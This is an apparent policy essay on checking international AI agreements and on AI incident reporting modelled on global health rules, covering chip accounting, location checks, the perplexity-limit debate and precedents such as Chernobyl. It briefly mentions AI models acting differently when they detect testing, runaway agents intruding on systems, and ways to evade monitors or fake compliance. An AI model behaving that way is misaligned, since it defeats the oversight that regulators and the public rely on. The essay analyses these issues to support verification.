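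Two companies are too few to prove that the scores are useless. Developers with the most capable models may test them more and disclose more, and so have more incidents on record, just as countries with good laboratories found more of their COVID-19 cases. Comparing incident rates would be fairer than comparing counts. Anthropic's search found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts may have come from tasks with no route to the internet. A useful rate would count only the runs in which a model could have reached a real system. If every developer published that rate, researchers could check whether companies with better scores had lower rates.

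## Checking AI agreements between states

WHO can ask a government about an outbreak and offer to send a team, but it cannot enter a country, take samples or demand hospital records without consent. Tanzania could therefore withhold its patients' records in 2019, and China could withhold the early genetic sequences that WHO's advisers still lacked in 2025. Governments that agreed to limit AI training would want better evidence than WHO gets, because a rival that secretly broke the limit could gain a military or commercial lead. Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres now, but most methods for checking what those chips compute still need years of work.

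### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It uses accounts of declared material, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that if a state refuses to cooperate, others can presume it is hiding a violation, and that an AI agreement could make the refusal itself a breach.

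Inspectors have still missed major violations. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing wrong, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly at a research centre the inspectors visited. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The inspectors had concentrated on what Iraq declared and had little chance to look elsewhere. In 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but it binds only the states that accept it.

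Strong powers may also go unused. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

### What an AI agreement would have to check

Suppose an agreement bars each country from training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless the model passes certain safety tests. Each country would need to know how many AI chips the others have, what those chips computed, and whether the tested models are the ones in use.

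Baker and colleagues separate declared from undeclared activity. For declared activity, a verifier checks that the country produced its models the way it says it did and that they have the required properties. To rule out undeclared activity, the verifier must also check that known data centres are doing nothing else and that there are no hidden ones. Inspectors in Iraq failed at a similar task, finding hidden sites.

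Computing power is an attractive thing to limit because large training runs need thousands of chips for months. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, reaching the limit takes

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A data centre with 50,000 such chips can provide 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for more than 39 million of those hours, too few remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this approach "compute accounting" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

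The task becomes much harder if several sites can train one model together. Ten such data centres together have 1,080 million chip-hours, so inspectors would have to account for about 94% of the total. Scher and Thiergart warn that even sites with about 5,000 chips might contribute to a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

| Method | What it can detect | What a rival could learn | Usable now? |
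|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip inventories | Chips missing from a declared site | Size and location of data centres | Yes, if outsiders can check them |
| On-site inspection | False chip counts, undeclared equipment | Layout and hardware, possibly more | Yes, but not continuously |
| Signal-delay checks | Chips far from their declared location | Approximate location | Technically feasible, but a state might fake the result |
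| Records kept by chips | Work that breaks the rules | Models, data and code, if security fails | Not securely enough against a state |
| Network taps and power sensors | Activity that does not match declared work | Traffic patterns or power use, and more if security fails | Not yet |
| Re-running samples of work | False training records | Code and data, unless both sides trust the site | Not yet |
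| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever staff reveal, including trade secrets | Yes, with uncertain reliability |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Whatever the agency can collect | Yes, with uncertain reliability |

### Counting and locating chips

Scher and Thiergart would begin with a country's own list of its chips, or with records from the factories that made them. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could not tell from the count or the cameras what the chips were computing.

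Secret data centres may be hard to find, but only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track the chips from the factory instead. That works only if smugglers cannot divert chips on the way and inspectors also count those already sold.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks that require less access than a permanent inspection team would. Video inspections are relatively established and are intrusive mainly during setup. An inspector could also ask a customer to return certain chips at short notice, which would be difficult if the customer had smuggled them abroad.

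Signal delay is the least intrusive of these checks. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A delayed reply can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could have another computer, close to the server, answer in the chip's place.

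*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable" because it needs no new technology. But inspection is labour-intensive and leaves gaps between visits. The most demanding form, which would add continuous monitoring for deception and tests that destroy sample chips, is not yet feasible.

This readiness assumes that governments will grant access. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce agreements through hardware, assesses technical feasibility but leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Those problems stopped WHO's members from accepting much milder checks.

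### Finding out what the chips did

Chips could record their own activity. Some already allow only approved software to start or protect data during processing. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the most detailed view of a chip's work. But a country may not trust a rival's chip manufacturer, and insecure chips might have to be replaced.

External devices avoid some of these difficulties because engineers could add them to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device would record all traffic as timestamped hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the data change. The operator would declare the data centre's work and later show on request that it matches the fingerprints. A verifier could then detect a false declaration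 without keeping a readable copy of the traffic. The method does not cover undeclared data centres.

Power sensors would let inspectors compare a site's electricity use with what its declared work should need. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could reliably identify the work if a state were trying to deceive the inspectors. They think this might become feasible if inspectors first had temporary access to the code and could learn how each kind of work draws power.

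They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough for answering users' questions but would make the group inefficient in a large training run. A page of text takes a few kilobytes, while one set of updates to a model with a trillion parameters takes 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Inspectors would need physical access to the hardware but would not need to see the code. New training methods that exchange less data would weaken this check.

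A verifier could also re-run samples of the declared work and see whether the results match. Suppose that a developer divides its training record into many short segments and falsifies 2% of them. If inspectors re-run 150 segments chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one false segment is

1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup> ≈ 95%.

The calculation assumes that a false segment always fails the check. A state might design code and data that reproduce correctly while concealing what the training was for, and researchers still need tests to catch this. The check would also have to run in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

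*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises a similar problem for software that classifies what chips are doing. A user might disguise forbidden work as permitted work, much as people word requests to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The paper also considers restrictions on training methods and data. If an agreement limited the use of AI-written training text, inspectors could search the data for it, but they would first have to confirm that the developer had actually trained on that data.

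Safety tests also need to be verified, because a country could submit a harmless model for testing and use a different one. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved, and confirming that the tested model is the one the country trained or deployed. Existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand an attack by a well-funded state. Even a genuine result may be misleading, since models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

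### Evidence from people

Whistleblowing and spying don't require new chips, and they are among the few ways to discover a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to those responsible. A small military team might keep secret a violation that would leak from a company with thousands of employees.

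A government can also punish people who talk, as happened to doctors in Wuhan. An agreement would need to give staff a confidential way to contact inspectors and protect those who did, possibly by offering them refuge abroad. Interviews could expose contradictions between employees' accounts, but some employees would lie successfully.

Intelligence agencies can collect evidence without the other country's permission. Their findings are harder to use publicly, because a government may not want to reveal how it got them, and other countries may suspect it of inventing them. Satellite images can support a claim, but Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement because they are less robust than the main methods.

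Using several methods to detect violations helps most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three methods misses a violation half the time, and their failures are independent, all three miss it only one time in eight. But a government that hides a data centre may also choose its staff, control its power records and keep it off the public internet. The methods would then tend to fail together, and the chance that all three miss the site could be much higher.

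Baker and colleagues conclude that six kinds of evidence could eventually provide strong assurance: chip features, network taps, power and similar sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They say states could probably get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. That is a reason to fund prototypes, and attempts to defeat them, before negotiating a treaty that depends on these methods.

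### Choosing a limit: the perplexity debate

Inspectors can check a limit only if the parties agree on what to measure. Computing power is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. Some of the models below that level advanced the frontier, so the limit in the earlier example would not have covered them.

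In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared measure. It describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of data. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model gives the tokens that actually follow the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then

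loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) ÷ *N*, and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>.

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

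On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman addressed the proposal to AI companies, but governments would have to answer the same questions.

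The first difficulty is comparing models from different developers. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. If one model treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, though its prediction is no better. An agreement could avoid this by using the same text for every model and measuring loss per character.

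Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December, objecting in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that uses rewards to train a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures below, which combine OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index.

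| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and calculated the scores itself, but OpenAI's own graph supports the point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from something other than pretraining.

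Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure. Under a perplexity limit, a developer wants its model to look worse than it is, whereas states had reason to make their health capacities look better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that always assigns the letter Z a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick, but a developer could choose training data that worsened the score more subtly. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to check for hidden abilities.

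Limiting only pretraining could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses progress after pretraining, so he and Kaplan disagree less about the facts than about how much weight to give perplexity.

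Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, even on its own, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They would favour it much more if it also restricted companies from stockpiling better training methods without using them. Otherwise, a company that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly. An agreement between governments would then be more fragile, because other governments might have little time to respond after discovering a violation.

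Kaplan would also measure a finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. These measures are more closely related to the dangers than a count of operations is, but they require much more access. An inspector can count chips without seeing a model, whereas measuring perplexity requires access to the pretrained model, and measuring the acceleration of research requires observing a company's daily work. A rival government is likely to resist each increase in access more strongly, so an agreement may have to combine a crude limit that outsiders can check with better measures that only a trusted third party sees.

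### Which commitments need inspection

Inspection matters most when a government could gain a lot from a secret violation and others would be slow to notice it. A limit on AI training meets both conditions. A country that kept to the limit while its rival trained a stronger model could be at a serious disadvantage, and might learn of the violation only when the rival used the model. Such a limit needs chip counts and inspections from the start, along with intelligence on hidden sites.

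Incident warnings are different because a government gains little strategic advantage by hiding a runaway agent's attack on another country's systems, and the victim may notice the attack anyway. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese presidents agreed in September 2026 on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel can start with reports alone, though each side should be able to ask about events it hears of elsewhere and expect an answer by a deadline. Governments could still easily hide embarrassing incidents that have no foreign victims.

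Peer review suits promises to build institutions. Visiting experts can tell whether a country has an AI testing institute with enough staff and computers, just as outside teams assess its public health laboratories. Peer review is less suited to a promise to test models before release. Allies may accept published results, but rivals would want proof that the tested model was the one released.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the United States and China can cooperate. The two countries could test some of the methods before agreeing on any limit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the United States could try out its location checks on exported chips, where they would already help to enforce American law. Such trials would show how often the checks raise false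 alarms and how easily smugglers defeat them. Catching a government that hides its own chips at home would be harder, because it could control the building, the staff and the network.

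## How far outbreaks and AI incidents are alike

Several writers have suggested the International Health Regulations as a model for handling AI incidents. Most of them want to copy the warning system: quick reports between governments, a short list of events that must always be reported, and an official who can declare an emergency. Outbreaks are a good comparison for designing a warning system but a poorer guide to obtaining evidence, because a few companies hold most of what anyone knows about an AI failure.

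### What people want to borrow

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a system centred on the United Nations. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The report borrows information-sharing, early warning and fast coordination between governments from the Regulations, and takes stronger powers from other fields: inspections from nuclear safety, binding rulings from world trade, and accident investigation from aviation and shipping. It also credits the Regulations with tracing the source of an outbreak and emergency quarantine, but WHO cannot order a quarantine, and it still lacks much of the Chinese data it requested on the origins of COVID-19.

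In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, takes an interest in WHO's power to declare an emergency. Truby wants governments to agree in advance what counts as an AI emergency, who coordinates the response, and which office in each country can be reached at any hour. The definition would cover events in which AI is only a suspected cause, since the first signs might look like an ordinary outage. But a declaration may achieve little by itself, as WHO found in February 2020.

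The NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises another article by Truby, which calls for a single authorised channel for communication and containment. That could reduce confusion about what the public should do. Requiring evidence to go through a single authorised channel would be a mistake, because much of the early news from Wuhan came through leaks and from a scientist who published without permission.

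In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) adapt a narrower part of the Regulations, the list of diseases, such as smallpox, that a state must always report. Their AI version lists three events: a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. Any of these would call for an international response before anyone had confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues think this is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

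The researchers tried all eight of their criteria on ten real incidents. Under the criteria, five would be escalated, two would get a lower-level alert and three would get no international response. Because the researchers were testing their own framework, the results are better evidence of where the criteria are hard to apply than of whether they work. One of the three incidents that would get no response was an alleged ricin plot in India, which was ruled out because nobody had confirmed that the accused used AI. Truby's approach would not have ruled it out for that reason. The Regulations are closer to Truby's approach here, because a state must notify WHO of a dangerous event even if it does not yet know the cause.

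In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow methods from disease surveillance but leave aside its legal duties. They adjust counts of AI incidents for late reports, media attention and how widely people use the system. A panel of experts then judges which of six phases a type of harm has reached, from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control.

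The World Internet Conference, using data from an OECD monitor, reports that AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Abraham and colleagues explain that raw counts can rise because AI has become more dangerous, because more people use it, or because incidents get more attention. The counts therefore need adjusting for use and attention before they can show a change in risk. If reports rose twentyfold while use rose fortyfold, for example, reported incidents relative to use would have halved.

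China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside epidemics, earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### Doubts and rival precedents

The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies and 59 existing institutions that could serve as models. With so many models, an advocate can find a precedent for almost any design, so finding one is weak evidence that the design would suit AI. The review warns that people who draw comparisons with organisations founded decades ago often underestimate how much global governance has changed. Governments now tend to extend old rules or adapt old institutions instead of creating new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements.

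This objection partly applies to the Regulations. They bind states that do not opt out, but only because WHO's constitution, which governments agreed in the 1940s, lets it make such rules. No AI body has a similar power, so governments that wanted to copy the opt-out procedure would first have to negotiate a treaty granting that power. They could copy the 24-hour deadlines and contact offices without a treaty.

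Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, see more promise in the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. All major economies suffered at once, officials understood how the damage was spreading, and the response relied mainly on institutions that already existed, such as central banks and finance ministries. They treat COVID-19 as a warning, because governments mostly acted separately even though WHO and its rules were in place. An AI crisis may not hurt all the major powers equally, in which case the financial precedent is too optimistic. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed the financial crisis.

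Other proposals draw on nuclear safety. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that American nuclear plants must report incidents within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity, and recommends contact points at both AI companies and the responsible government agency. An article in Just Security calls for national AI safety institutes, including China's, to exchange data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders. It also supports notification agreements similar to nuclear hotlines.

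These proposals look much like the health rules, with a named office and a deadline of about a day. The choice of precedent therefore matters more for enforcement than for the design of a warning system. The American nuclear regulator can fine a plant or shut it down, whereas WHO has no comparable power over states.

### What they have in common

AI incidents and outbreaks share four features that make a duty to warn useful. The harm can cross borders, and an early warning helps others prepare. Speaking up often harms whoever knows first, through lost trade or lawsuits. Outsiders also tend to see part of the evidence, as Hugging Face did when it noticed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.

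The Chernobyl nuclear disaster had all four features too. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days later. Governments agreed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within months. The four features are therefore common to many accidents that cross borders. They support a duty to warn other countries, but they are no reason to model that duty on the International Health Regulations in particular.

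Digital harm can also spread faster than a virus. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. A report sent 24 hours after discovery would have reached most victims too late. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. For attacks this fast, a warning about the weakness is more useful than a report of the attack, if people act on it. Gomez and colleagues found that no binding AI framework required reports of near misses, whereas international aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame.

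Some AI harms have no clear beginning, which makes them hard to cover with any rule about reporting events. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Some of them would have had these problems anyway, so we can't tell from this figure how many the chatbot harmed. A rule limited to sudden events would cover none of these cases, but requiring a report for each one would produce more reports than the recipient could handle.

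Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from banks, which track fraud losses and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Regulations similarly require local health workers to look for more illness or death than is normal for the place and season. To apply this approach to chatbots, companies would have to use the same definitions of harm and publish figures regularly, so that a regulator could tell what was normal.

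### Where they differ

An outbreak can start in any country, and patients, doctors, travellers and foreign laboratories may all have some of the evidence. By contrast, one company holds most of the evidence about a frontier model. A developer may see that its model gave someone dangerous help but not what that person did next, and the victims may never learn that a model was involved. Models that anyone can download are a partial exception, because outside researchers can examine them directly.

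Having so few companies to watch makes full compliance easier. Suppose that each party has a 95% chance of meeting its reporting duties in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is

0.95<sup>6</sup> ≈ 74% for six developers, and 0.95<sup>196</sup> ≈ 0.004% for 196 states.

AI developers can afford good monitoring, so they can rarely blame a lapse on a lack of capacity, as many governments could under the International Health Regulations. This makes compliance easier to achieve than in health. It is also harder to check, because when a developer doesn't report an incident, few others can provide the missing information.

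The concentration of developers in a few countries also makes an international duty to warn harder to sustain. Any country may need a warning about a neighbour's outbreak one year and owe one the next. With AI, the United States and China would send most of the warnings about frontier models, and most other countries would mainly receive them. Those two countries have less reason to accept the duty unless they get something back, such as reports of how their models fail abroad.

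NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* argues that the main obstacle to cooperation lies between governments and companies, not between East and West. This is more convincing for a developer's first report to its government than for the warning that government should then give other countries. A government can legally require its own developers to report to it, but no one can force the government to pass the warning on.

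Voluntary disclosure is harder for AI incidents than for outbreaks because a model, unlike a virus, is a company's valuable asset. A developer that explains a failure may reveal trade secrets or give evidence to people who are suing it. The difference is only partial, because governments bargain over pathogen samples, and that dispute has delayed the Pandemic Agreement. But ownership makes enforcement easier, because a court can identify the company responsible, fine it and order it to switch the model off.

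National rivalry adds to the secrecy. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. This is a serious obstacle to treaty verification but a small one to incident warnings, because a warning need not include the weights.

Laboratories can usually confirm which virus made a patient ill, even if its origin remains in dispute. After an AI failure, the developer, the customer and an outside contractor may each blame the others, or an attacker. Anthropic's four incidents, for example, involved both its models' behaviour and a partner's mistake in setting up the tests. Such disputes make compliance harder under rules like the EU's code of practice, which start the deadline when a company learns that its model was involved. A company can then delay its report by continuing to doubt the cause. Starting the deadline at credible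 suspicion, as Truby's approach implies, would remove much of that excuse.

Unlike epidemiologists, who cannot replay an epidemic, AI investigators can run the same model through the same situation many times, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Claude Mythos 5. But they need the original version of the model and its settings, and the developer may change both within weeks.

Rapid change also makes compliance harder to judge in other ways. The World Internet Conference says international negotiations take years, while AI systems change monthly or even weekly. WHO published its 2025 evaluation of Laos eight months after the visit, which is a tolerable delay for a laboratory network. An audit of an AI model published after the same delay might describe a product its developer had already replaced. But a developer can correct or withdraw a model it runs on its own computers much faster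 than a country can build a laboratory. Rules should let the developer do so at once, but require it to keep a copy of the faulty version for investigators.

### What one regime's record can show

The global health record is most informative about features of the system that changed over time, because researchers could compare behaviour before and after each change. WHO simplified its self-assessment form, gained the freedom to publish outbreak news without a government's consent, and helped offer vaccine to countries that reported meningitis. Researchers cannot make this comparison for penalties.

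Comparing the Regulations with a stricter agreement would not fully establish whether penalties improve compliance. If states obeyed 90% of the rules in a treaty with penalties and 60% in one without, the penalties might explain the difference, but governments may also accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases in which similar parties faced different rules for reasons unrelated to their willingness to comply.

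American state laws may soon let researchers test whether a shorter reporting deadline produces earlier warnings or only less detailed ones. From January 2027, New York and California will require reports of the same kinds of incident, but New York's deadline will be much shorter. Researchers would need both states to grant access to the reports, and California keeps its reports confidential.

Other regimes could help with questions that the health record cannot answer:

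| Regime | Why it may be informative about AI | What its record could test |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation accident investigation | Companies make the product and hold much of the evidence | Whether companies share near misses when investigators assign no blame |
| EU rules on digital failures in finance | Private companies report to regulators under numerical thresholds | Whether numbers catch more incidents than general wording |
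| California's rules on self-driving cars | Companies testing an AI product must report collisions | How much press coverage misses |
| World Trade Organization | Its rulings bind powerful states | Whether governments obey rulings that hurt their own industries |

The financial rules are more specific than most AI laws. According to Gomez and colleagues, the thresholds for an incident include affecting more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasting over 24 hours, reaching two or more EU countries, and costing more than €100,000. Companies must also group incidents that share a cause, so that many small failures can count as one large one.

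Self-driving cars offer the most direct evidence about AI. Abraham and colleagues compared 75 incidents from a database based on press reports with the collision reports that California requires. Reports in the database lagged behind events by an average of 170 days, far longer than any deadline in the new AI laws. California also records the miles the cars drive, so researchers can calculate a rate. But a collision is easier to recognise than an AI agent's misuse of a password, so reporting on cars may be more complete than reporting on frontier models would be.

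People outside the responsible organisation helped to raise the alarm over Chernobyl, the Wuhan outbreak and the attack on Hugging Face. This pattern is more reliable because it recurred under different rules, and it makes a strong case for giving outsiders a formal way to report. But these cases are well known partly because someone noticed them, so they cannot show how often similar events stay secret.
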